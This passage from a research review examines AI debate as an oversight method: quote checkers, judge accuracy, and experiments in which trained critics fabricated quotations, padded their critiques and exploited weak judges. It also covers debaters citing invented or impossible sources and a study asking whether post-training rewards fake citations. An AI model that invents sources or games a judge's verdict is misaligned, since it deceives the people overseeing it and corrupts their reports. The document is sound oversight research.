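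The most obvious difference between the human raters and the AI judges is that only the humans could open the sources, but this can't fully explain why they judged differently. Only the human raters clearly penalised numbered citations that had no entry in the reference list, a flaw anyone can see without opening a source. To isolate the effect of access, a researcher would have to let some AI judges open the sources, or stop some of the human raters from doing so.

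Hou and colleagues measured the number, variety and age of the sources and whether the numbering was consistent. These measures don't compare each claim with its source, so they can't show whether people reward citations that fail to support the claim. The answer could also depend on who the raters are. Miroyan and colleagues' *Search Arena* (2025) collected users' preferences about AI search systems. If those users preferred answers with more citations, whatever the sources said, this would not contradict the results from SciArena, whose raters were researchers and probably more used to checking references.

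The researchers who rated answers in SciArena could open the cited papers, but the results don't separate those who read them from those who only looked at the reference list. A rater who never opens a source has to judge the citation by its appearance, as the AI judges did.

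## AI debates in which quotations are checked against a text

Judges who cannot open a source have to assess a citation by how it looks. In the best-known debate experiments of 2023 and 2024, a quote checker compared quotations with the source for the judges. These experiments produced the first clear successes for debate. In one, the researchers also had debaters argue without quoting, which gives the most direct evidence of how much debate depends on checkable text. The debaters and AI judges were models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so some of the results may no longer hold.

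### How the quote checker works

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described an early version of the checker, which already marked each tagged quotation as verified or unverified. The judge had instructions to distrust unverified quotations and any words in ordinary quotation marks. The checker marked a quotation with one miscopied word as unverified, just as it did a wholly invented sentence.

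Khan and colleagues adopted this design in 2024, checking quotations with an exact-match search that ignored punctuation and capitalization. In the next round, both debaters could see which quotations had been marked as matching the text and could use the marks against each other. Debaters were also encouraged in their instructions to point out when an opponent had quoted nothing.

In the street-light debate, this program would treat debater A's quotations from the council's report as follows.

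| What A puts between the tags | Is it faithful? | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "burglaries on the relit streets fell by 12%" | Yes | Verified |
| "Burglaries ... fell by 12% in the year after installation" | Yes, the dots only shorten it | Unverified |
| "Burglaries on the relit streets fell by 12% in the year after installation on similar streets" | No, it runs two sentences together | Verified |
| "safer" | The word is in the report but shows nothing by itself | Verified |

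The second quotation fails because the words on either side of the dots are not next to each other in the report. An honest debater can avoid this by copying the whole passage, much as the rules of policy debate require. The third quotation passes because the program removes the full stop between the report's two sentences. The program would catch this if it kept full stops in the comparison.

The program that marks quotations as verified also can't check what a debater says about them. One of Khan and colleagues' debates was about how the narrator of a story regards Ildwar Gorb, a man who claims to come from another planet. A debater quoted the narrator's words "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" and told the judge that they showed a complete lack of faith or admiration.

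Michael and colleagues used a different system in 2023, in which a debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations from the story. The judge saw the quotations highlighted, and a side panel listed all the quotations so far in the order they appear in the story. The panel can help the judge notice when a debater presents a line from early in the story as if it came after a later event, which exact matching would miss.

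The 250-character limit also forced debaters to choose what to quote. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of a story per round. Without a limit, debaters could paste in the whole story, and the judge would no longer need the debaters. Radhakrishnan set no limit but found that debaters quoted about the same amount throughout training. Khan and colleagues capped each debater's argument at 150 words, including quotations.

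### Early failures and the first success

The first debates on QuALITY, the story questions described earlier, were between people. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave each side one turn, and later two. According to Kenton and colleagues, who reviewed this work in 2024, neither version significantly improved the accuracy of the human judges.

Michael and colleagues then found that judges answered correctly 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, again with people in every role. They had recruited better debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Their judges could also question the debaters and ask for as many rounds as they wanted. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text.

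It is unclear which of these changes made the difference. There is some evidence that the extra rounds helped. In a third of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge had stopped either after a single round, as every judge must in a one-turn debate, or immediately after changing their mind, before either debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning.

The scoring gave judges little reason to stop so early. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped at 80% on the right answer would score −0.32, while one who took two more rounds and reached 95% would score −0.17.

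Extra rounds seem to matter less for AI judges. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. The debaters' skill is therefore a more likely explanation, at least for AI judges.

Skill may also explain why Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the experts. They suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving the judge as a consultant or at arguing as a debater, or that they had not worked hard enough on its instructions. They had also made the task difficult by excluding questions that one or two sentences of the story would answer, so a debater could rarely win with a single quotation.

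Radhakrishnan got better results by training the models. In his debates, each side wrote one opening statement without seeing the other's. He trained versions of Claude 2 to write statements that persuaded the judge, and trained the judge to predict the right answer. On 500 questions not used in training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained the same way but without the debaters' statements, stayed at about 67%, so the benefit of reading the statements grew from about 6 points to 11.

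*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another experiment in which trained debaters argued about stories hidden from the judge and had their quotations verified. The results also suggested that training models to debate produced stronger arguments than training them as consultants.

### How well judges did with the checker

Khan and colleagues selected among drafts instead of retraining their debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the program checked the quotations in all of them. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, then read each draft beside a stock reply asserting that the opponent's answer was better. It estimated the probability that it would choose the debater's answer, and the draft with the highest estimate went into the debate. In the debate about Gorb, one draft got 99.98% and another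 95.4%.

The quotations were already marked at this stage, so a model that discounted unverified ones would tend to reject drafts containing them. This is probably one reason debaters built on every base model used more verified quotations when the researchers selected or revised their drafts. The checker could therefore change how debaters argued as well as what the judge believed.

The table shows the judges' accuracy. The last column is for judges who could read the story themselves, and its human figure comes from the readers who tested the QuALITY questions.

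| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story. For human judges, the share depends on how accurate they would have been if they had read the story. Debate closed 97% of the gap if that accuracy is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%. It is probably above 89%, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly.

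The human results come from 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 verdicts. The judge could question the AI systems in half the protocols and received a finished transcript in the rest. Debate beat consultancy in both cases, but asking questions did not make debate more accurate.

Consultants and debaters used the same quote checker, so it can't account for the difference in accuracy between consultancy and debate. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by 10 points for human judges and 22 points for GPT-4-Turbo. In 74% of mistaken consultancy verdicts, the human judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

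Khan and colleagues also found that the AI judge's accuracy fell as they made consultants more persuasive but rose as they made debaters more persuasive, because debaters improved more when defending the right answer than when defending the wrong one. This is encouraging for debate, but the debaters had the quotation checker throughout, so the trend doesn't show that persuasive skill would favour the truth if debaters could make up their quotations.

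### When the honest debater picks the wrong quotation

Human judges gave the wrong verdict in 12% of the debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of each of these debates and recorded what contributed to the mistake, often finding more than one cause.

| Contribution to a mistaken verdict | Share of mistakes in debates |
|---|---|
| The honest debater chose poor quotations | 67% |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent adequately | 26% |
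| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The right answer needed large inferences beyond the text | 14% |
| The honest debater used unverified quotations | 0% |

The honest debater often failed to quote a line in the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved a claim by the dishonest debater. Another common fault was repeating an earlier quotation instead of adding a new one. A quote checker can't correct either fault, because it checks only the quotations that debaters choose. Debaters that are better at searching the text would help more.

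Combining several verdicts on the same question, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so the combined verdict drew on several sets of quotations as well as several judges. Khan and colleagues did not settle which helped more. Poor quotations contributed to two-thirds of the mistakes, so the variety of quotations may well have mattered. If so, having six people judge the same debate would help less than having each judge a different one.

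### Quotations, arguments or both

To find out how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of the protocol. In one, GPT-4-Turbo could only quote the story. In another, it could only argue in its own words. In the third, the normal version, it could do both. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge.

The judge was most accurate with quotations only, less accurate with the normal version, and least accurate with arguments only, which also gave the worst results in consultancy. Khan and colleagues concluded that experts defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when they don't have to quote, and are more persuasive when they can use any words of their own. They kept the normal version anyway because it is more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

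The judge did best when it saw only a list of quotations, which is awkward for debate because such a list contains no criticism of the other side. Kenton and colleagues read the result as a sign that quote verification contributes more to accuracy than argument does. They added that extra rounds didn't help either, so answering the opponent may bring little advantage in these debates. They also doubted that people overseeing much more capable AI systems would have a tool comparable to quote verification.

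The choice of questions may partly explain why quotations alone did so well. Every careful reader of the story had chosen the right answer, so the text as a whole must support it fairly clearly. The debater defending that answer therefore has good lines to quote. The other debater has to find lines that look good out of context and, in this version, can't explain them to the judge. Quotations alone would probably favour the right answer much less in a dispute where each side can quote several respectable studies.

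People may also get more from arguments than GPT-4-Turbo did, but Khan and colleagues tested the three versions only with an AI judge. Debaters' inadequate answers to their opponents contributed to a quarter of the human judges' mistakes, which suggests that rebuttals mattered to those judges. However, 81% of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

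### Seeing the text and checking it

The poor results with only arguments are consistent with Khan and colleagues' concern, mentioned earlier, that without verified evidence a dishonest debater could invent a rival story. However, they don't show that checking quotations was what prevented debaters from doing so.

When the debaters could no longer quote, the judge lost both the verification marks and the story's own words. Even without a checker, a judge might learn a lot from reading passages of the story, provided that the debaters copied most of them honestly. Kenton and colleagues therefore go further than the experiment allows when they credit the verification.

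Separating the two would take at least two more versions of the protocol, the middle rows of this table.

| Version | Does the judge see the story's words? | Do false quotations reach the judge? | Does the judge see marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | No | Debaters do not quote | No |
| Quotations without marks | Yes | Yes | No |
| False quotations deleted, no marks | Yes | No | No |
| Normal version | Yes | Yes, marked as unverified | Yes |

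The difference between the first and third rows would show the value of seeing genuine text, and that between the second and fourth would show the value of the marks. If judges did almost as well in the second row as in the fourth, that would suggest that long quotations help a judge even when nobody checks them.

That result would depend on the debaters, though. GPT-4-Turbo mostly quoted accurately, and weaker debaters were more likely to make up quotations. The models had also been trained by their developers to be honest, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, so Khan and colleagues put considerable effort into instructions to prevent concessions. With such debaters, unmarked quotations might look safe because few of them were false. A debater trained only to win would have an incentive to fabricate quotations if it was told that nobody was checking them. The experimenter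 would therefore need to tell the debaters whether a checker is in use, and to include some debaters that will lie.

### Whether AI judges take notice of the marks

A checker is useful only if the judge acts on its marks. At first, Khan and colleagues' AI judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones.

The researchers edited finished debates on 150 questions. Without changing the wording of the quotations, they removed one debater's tags or changed them from "verified" to "unverified". Under the original instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever debater's tags they edited. They then explained the quote system more explicitly and added advice about it to the part of the instructions that guides the judge's reasoning. After that, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations were tagged "unverified" and low when the honest debater's were.

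This test comes closer than the three-version experiment to isolating the effect of the marks, because the judge saw the same words each time. It shows that a mark alone can change a verdict. But the relabelled quotations were genuine, so the test doesn't show how often the checker protects a judge from false ones. To measure that, the experimenters would have to insert invented quotations and compare the judge's accuracy with and without the marks.

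The low accuracy when the honest debater lost its marks also shows how a false alarm could lead the judge to the wrong answer. If an honest debater shortens a passage with an ellipsis, the quotation will fail the check, and a judge that obeys the marks will decide against that debater. This danger was small with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. The honest side's unverified quotations contributed to 3% of human judges' mistakes in consultancy and to none in debate.

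Better instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. Khan and colleagues report that their AI judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to. Current judges may be less trusting, since nearly all the models in the 2026 rerun of CALM gave lower scores to answers with invented citations. But those judges were reacting to references that looked wrong, which is a different skill from distrusting a plausible quotation because it is labelled unverified.

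### Debates with no hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the success on QuALITY extended to other tasks. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. Three sets came with a text that only the debaters could read, and a checker like Khan and colleagues' marked the passages the debaters copied from it. The researchers asked for "passages" because models asked for "quotes" had looked for dialogue and found nothing to copy from articles without characters.

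On these three sets, debate beat both consultancy and the naive baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, which did no better than the baseline. All the judges did better still when they read the text themselves.

Five other question sets covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, and had no text to quote. Debate still beat consultancy on these, but its advantage over asking the judge directly mostly disappeared.

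| Judge | Debate compared with asking the judge directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which had no information that it lacked. Debate also made no significant difference on the ninth set, which combined text and images.

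Other experiments had similar results. Before turning to QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 both debate and judge questions from ten standard tests, with no hidden text. On nine of the ten tests, debate did worse than the best method that didn't use debate. They also had Claude 2 judge debates between GPT-4 models and saw no improvement. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* reports results similar to Kenton and colleagues' on school mathematics questions, using 100 generated wrong answers with proofs.

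Tasks with hidden text differ from the others in what the judge knows as well as in what it can check, so the whole contrast can't be attributed to the quote checker. A judge that can't read the text knows very little at the start, so almost any honest information helps. On general knowledge or mathematics, the judge may already know the answer, and a skilful debater arguing for the wrong one can talk it out of a correct first guess.

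Kenton and colleagues used the same difficult science questions in two tasks, one with a hidden text and one without, which looks like a fairer comparison. But the text was an expert's explanation of the right answer, so nearly every useful passage in it would favour the honest debater. Success on that task would therefore be weak evidence that debate works when sources disagree.

In another comparison, one AI system chose which answer to defend, either alone or against an opponent. On the tasks with hidden text, it chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 88%. Judges were more accurate on these tasks without the opponent. With the opponent, they were much more likely to notice when the AI system had chosen wrongly, but they also rejected more right answers. For oversight, catching more errors may matter more than rejecting some right answers, because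 without an opponent a judge's approval would reinforce the system's mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues also examined 24 debates without hidden text in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's reasoning. A quote checker would not have helped, because the judge already had everything it needed to check the argument.

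The other 12 debates used questions from TruthfulQA, which tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its own answer. Only one debate was impossible to judge without verified information from outside it. The sample is too small to show much about how common such cases are, and the debaters were not instructed to support their claims with sources. Debaters who cite studies freely would give the judge many more claims that need outside verification.

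## AI debates without a quote checker, and what training on the judge's verdict rewards

Two experiments tested debate on real-world claims without a quote checker. In both, people judged the claims more accurately after a debate than before it, although they could not consult the sources.

### COVID-19 claims with web addresses

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could question them between the three rounds.

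| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Among sceptical judges, the difference between the two protocols could be chance (p = 0.2).

Accuracy in consultancy depended heavily on which answer the consultant had to defend, which the average doesn't show. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Even people who started with the right answer gave it up in about half of the sessions where a consultant argued against it.

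The choice of judges favours debate in this comparison. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges' starting accuracy was similar in both protocols, so this selection may explain only a small part of the ten-point difference. But it could explain more if careful people also learn more from an argument.

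The debaters cited web pages by URL. The judges had no access to the pages, and Rahman and colleagues describe no program that compared the debaters' claims with the sources, so only the opposing debater could have checked a citation during a debate.

The debaters did not have the full pages either. For each claim, the researchers took the short extracts shown for the top 15 web search results and had GPT-4o expand them to provide enough text to cite. They took care that the expanded extracts reflected the originals. Still, a debater who copied one word for word might have been quoting GPT-4o rather than the web page, so an exact-match check against the expanded extracts would not have shown that the page contained those words.

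The material included reliable sources supporting the true version of each claim and misinformation supporting the false version. Reliable sources were easier to find, so the honest debater probably had better evidence to choose from. That would make its task easier than in a dispute where respectable studies disagree.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the debates with AI judges. They gave some of these judges a human participant's background and COVID-19 beliefs, and told them to treat evidence as verified only if the debater supplied both the evidence and a web address. An invented finding with an invented address would meet this standard. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, "verified" at least meant that the quoted words appeared in the story.

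The AI judges with a human background were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew that background, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without one. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the human backgrounds, but the two groups of judges and their debaters also had different instructions about evidence. The rule about addresses may have raised the judges' accuracy, lowered it or had no effect.

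### What the transcripts contain

Some of the published transcripts contain claims that should have made a judge suspicious. One debate was about the claim that most coronaviruses are more common in winter, which the dataset counts as true. The debater arguing against it cited a 2016 review in the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. When the AI judge asked what the review had found, the debater replied that SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, did not follow a winter pattern.

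A review from 2016 cannot have discussed a virus that emerged in late 2019. The judge could have noticed this without reading the review, because the same debater had given both dates, but the judge sided with that debater. The opponent could not object because the reply came in the last speech of the debate. The transcript doesn't show how much the review contributed to the verdict.

In one consultancy, the claim was that men had been less likely than women to take precautions against the virus, which is also true according to the dataset. The consultant had to deny it, and cited a study in the *Journal of Health Psychology* and a survey by the American Psychological Association. When the AI judge asked for sample sizes, the consultant said the study had over 2,000 participants and the survey over 3,000. When the judge asked what else might explain the results, the consultant said the researchers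 had accounted for regional differences.

The consultant never gave a title or an address for the study, and the judge accepted the wrong answer. GPT-4o may have invented the numbers, but we can't tell from the transcript alone. The judge asked the questions a careful reader would ask about any study, but without access to the study, those questions only let the consultant add more details that the judge couldn't check.

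A debater who cites a web page can still leave out important details from it. In a debate on whether men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, one debater cited a web page for the finding that men produced three times more. In another session, a consultant citing the same page said that this result concerned people without symptoms. If the consultant was right, the debater had left out an important restriction. The opponent did not mention it either. The human judge initially believed, correctly, that the claim was false, but ended the debate 78% confident that it was true.

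Sometimes the opponent did make good use of a source. In a debate on whether most recovered patients develop antibodies, the dishonest debater cited a study in which some patients had undetectable levels. The honest debater pointed out that 94% of the patients in the same study had higher levels than uninfected people. The human judge switched from the wrong answer to the right one.

Rahman and colleagues chose these transcripts to illustrate how judges' beliefs changed, so they can't show how common such errors are. Some of the published sessions with AI judges had web sources and others did not. Comparing the judges' accuracy with and without them would give a rough idea of what the sources contribute, but the main results don't include this comparison.

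### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one of them, in which 92 people answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Nineteen of them corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. In the consultancy experiment, the consultant did not make people more accurate, since 16 of 80 corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one, but did raise their average confidence from 57% to 73%.

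The debates covered ten technologies and discoveries, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words. It had no hidden text to quote from, and the researchers told the human judges not to look anything up.

Some of the statements under debate already named a source. One pair, for example, reported a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey. The true statement was that McKinsey expects 2,000 to 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030, and the false one was that it expects the first by then. The false statement credits McKinsey with a forecast it did not make, but the name can't favour either side because it appears in both.

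Judges could sometimes check a claim against their own memory. Each debater had to defend a broader position as well as the specific statement, so the debater defending a false statement about American aviation policy also had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Its opponent replied that the Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. A judge who remembered the Concorde had a reason to believe the opponent without looking anything up.

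Neither study isolates the effect of citations. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, but both protocols used web sources. Carro and colleagues compared judgments before and after a debate, and the difference combines the effects of reasoning, facts and named sources.

AI judges gave mixed results in Carro and colleagues' debates. The table shows the accuracy of six judges that the researchers had not told to hold a particular belief.

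| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models already contained the relevant facts, so a debate could add little. This may also explain the earlier results without hidden text. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended up at about chance accuracy.

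### Judges that check and judges that repeat

An AI judge can fail to check an argument even when it has everything it needs to do so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports experiments on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in which the judge had all the relevant information. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

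Suppose the critic says that a program gives the wrong output for an empty list. The judge can work through the program with an empty list to check the claim. Or it can reject the answer, writing that the program fails on empty lists, as the critic has shown. The second response reads as if the judge had checked, but the judge has only repeated the critic's claim.

The researchers compared debate with a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are right.

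| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

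With simpler instructions, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points, so the wording of the instructions matters a good deal.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Once a critic was present, the judges in these two pairs also had verification rates that were lower by tens of percentage points, and they tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead of testing it.

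Both conditions held in the successful pairs and both failed in the others, so we can't tell from five pairs which matters more. The explanation is still plausible, because a judge that repeats the critic will be about as accurate as the critic, so the critic helps only if it is more accurate than the judge would be alone.

Telling the judge to check more carefully would help with the program and the empty list, but not with debater A's police survey, which it cannot look up.

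In the successful pairs, debate helped the judges mainly by making them approve fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same.

### Training against a judge that can see the evidence

The models in these debates were not trained to win. When the judge's verdict is the reward, training can reward a model for exploiting whatever the judge fails to check. Kenton and colleagues tested this in their 2026 training experiments, in which one player (Alice) proposed a solution to a mathematics problem and another (Bob) critiqued it. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both roles. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training.

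The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Neither reward depended on the correct answer, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% when she trained by debating a critic, Bob, and at 72.6% when she trained without him. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell without Bob but held up for much longer with him. This difference matters more than the difference in peak accuracy because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

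In another experiment, the researchers' prompts encouraged the model to be deceptive, but training still made its solutions more accurate. Accuracy peaked higher with debate than without it. In this setting, then, the judge's verdict rewarded correct work often enough that the incentive to win outweighed the prompts.

Bob could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and reduced his reward when he exceeded the limit. They think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it in some way like this.

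A word limit also leaves less room for citations, but an invented citation takes very few words. The limit hurts honest critics more because, as Kenton and colleagues note, it can stop a critic from explaining a real error clearly.

### Fabricated quotations from a text the judge can read

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic learned to fabricate quotations, and these easily swayed the judge. The judge had the text that the critic claimed to be quoting, and searching it for the quoted words takes no mathematical skill. The judge was therefore fooled because it didn't check the quotations.

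This result suggests that giving a judge a library of sources may not help much if the judge doesn't compare quotations with a text it already has. An exact-match program makes that comparison every time and would catch this trick.

Adding a turn for Alice to answer Bob made up for the weaker judge. A rebuttal can point the judge to the missing words, much as Bob's pointer does in the theoretical protocols described earlier. By contrast, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. The critics in that study had not trained against the judge and so had not learned to deceive it, which may have left less for a rebuttal to correct.

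If Bob attributes to Alice a step that she never wrote, her rebuttal works because the judge can check her solution. If he cites a theorem from a paper that doesn't exist, she can only say that she has never heard of it.

Kenton and colleagues instructed the judge to reject any advanced result from outside the problem that an argument cited without proof. If a solution included the line "by a 2019 theorem, the sum is 42" without proving the theorem, the judge could not count the theorem in its favor. This instruction is a stricter version of the advice to British Parliamentary debaters to explain facts instead of citing them.

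The rule removes the benefit of inventing a theorem, but it also penalises an honest player who relies on a real one. That penalty is tolerable in school competition mathematics, where a solution rarely needs an advanced result that its author can't prove on the spot. The rule would do much more harm in the street-light debate, where it would exclude the council's genuine figures along with the invented survey.

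None of the main results compares judges with and without this instruction, so they don't show whether it made a difference. A direct test would train the same players against both kinds of judge and count how often they cite outside results, real or invented.

### Why a similar experiment went worse

Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau published a similar experiment in 2026 with a less encouraging result. They also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on.

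Kenton and colleagues, who used harder problems and stronger models, think the difficulty of the problems explains much of the difference. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens.

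Training on the judge's verdict might encourage a critic to deceive when problems are easy. Suppose Bob, the critic, exposes every wrong solution Alice gives and can also persuade the judge to reject 20% of her right ones. If Alice is right half the time, deception raises Bob's share of wins from 50% to 60%. If the problems are easier and she is right 95% of the time, it raises his share from 5% to 24%. Most of his wins then come from misleading the judge, so most of the arguments that training reinforces are misleading.

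Debates with assigned sides may have a similar problem. A debater assigned the wrong answer can win only if the judge makes a mistake, so in that role it is rewarded only for arguments that mislead the judge. Whether those arguments contain invented sources depends on what the judge fails to check. Neither mathematics experiment shows whether debaters invent sources, since solutions to competition problems rarely need them.

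### Whether ordinary training already rewards invented citations

Language models may have learned to fabricate citations before anyone trains them to debate. Developers first train a base model to predict text. In post-training, they then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or other models prefer. If these raters prefer answers that look well sourced and don't check the sources, post-training could reward fabricated citations.

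In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea with 900 questions on American case law, scientific papers and medicine. He registered his predictions before questioning any model. He used twelve versions of openly available models from different stages of training, and later added three more.

The questions came in three equal groups. The first had well-known sources. The second had sources that few people had cited, so a model was unlikely to remember them. The third had no correct source, so any citation a model gave was fabricated. If models fabricate only because they can't recall a source, they should behave much the same on the second and third groups. If training rewards fabrication, Naboulsi expected their behavior to differ between those two groups, because an honest answer looks different in each.

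Changing only the prompt gave the clearest result. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models, while three of the four base models fabricated less and the fourth fabricated more. The change was 47.8 percentage points larger for post-trained models than for base models in the first twelve versions and 41.5 points larger in all fifteen.

Longer answers have more room for fabricated citations, so Naboulsi also tested a prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without asking for sources. The request for citations had a separate effect of 28.4 points in his corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the analysis he originally registered. The direction is the same in both, but the size depends heavily on the data processing.

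This finding matters for debate because debaters are often told to cite sources. In their prompts, Rahman and colleagues told debaters that evidence quality was crucial and that they should use verifiable facts, statistics and expert opinions. These debaters usually had web sources to draw on. A debater with the same instructions but no sources would be closer to the models in Naboulsi's experiment.

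Fabrication was also more common after post-training in general, at 56.7% compared with 4.8% before it. This doesn't by itself show that raters rewarded fabrication. A base model often continues a text instead of answering the question, so it may give fewer citations of any kind, including invented ones.

Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, but the study found no such concentration. With twelve model versions, it had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered, so it could easily have missed one. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The null result counts against the pattern he had expected from reward hacking, though a smaller effect remains possible.

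He then trained a simple preference model on the visible features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed, to test what a careless evaluator would reward. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This shows that an evaluator who counts sources without opening them would favour the models that fabricate more, but it doesn't show that the models' developers used such an evaluator.

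Debaters trained against current AI judges might instead learn to cite less, or to invent sources that fit the topic better. The 2026 judges in the rerun of CALM marked down answers with invented citations, at least when the references looked out of place. Invented sources that fit the topic better would also be harder for a human judge to recognise as fake.

All of Naboulsi's rates depend on an AI checker that searched the web for each citation. He compared its verdicts with labels that one person assigned by hand without seeing the verdicts. Because only one person did the labeling, we don't know how often two people would agree. When a reference had a wrong detail, he chose to count it as fabricated only if it pointed to a different work from the intended one, and otherwise as an ordinary error.

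The checker's searches became less reliable while Naboulsi was collecting data. The checker then failed to confirm some works that exist, which made models appear to fabricate more than they did. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits. He also tested whether the problem affected some experimental conditions more than others, because uneven errors could create a false difference between them.

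Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven." Post-trained models may cite invented sources because training rewarded answers that looked well sourced. They may also have learned to do what a prompt asks, and so supply citations on request whether or not they know any. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the reward during training, for example by rewarding one copy of a model for every citation and another only for citations of real sources.

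## Whether source checks restore the judge's accuracy

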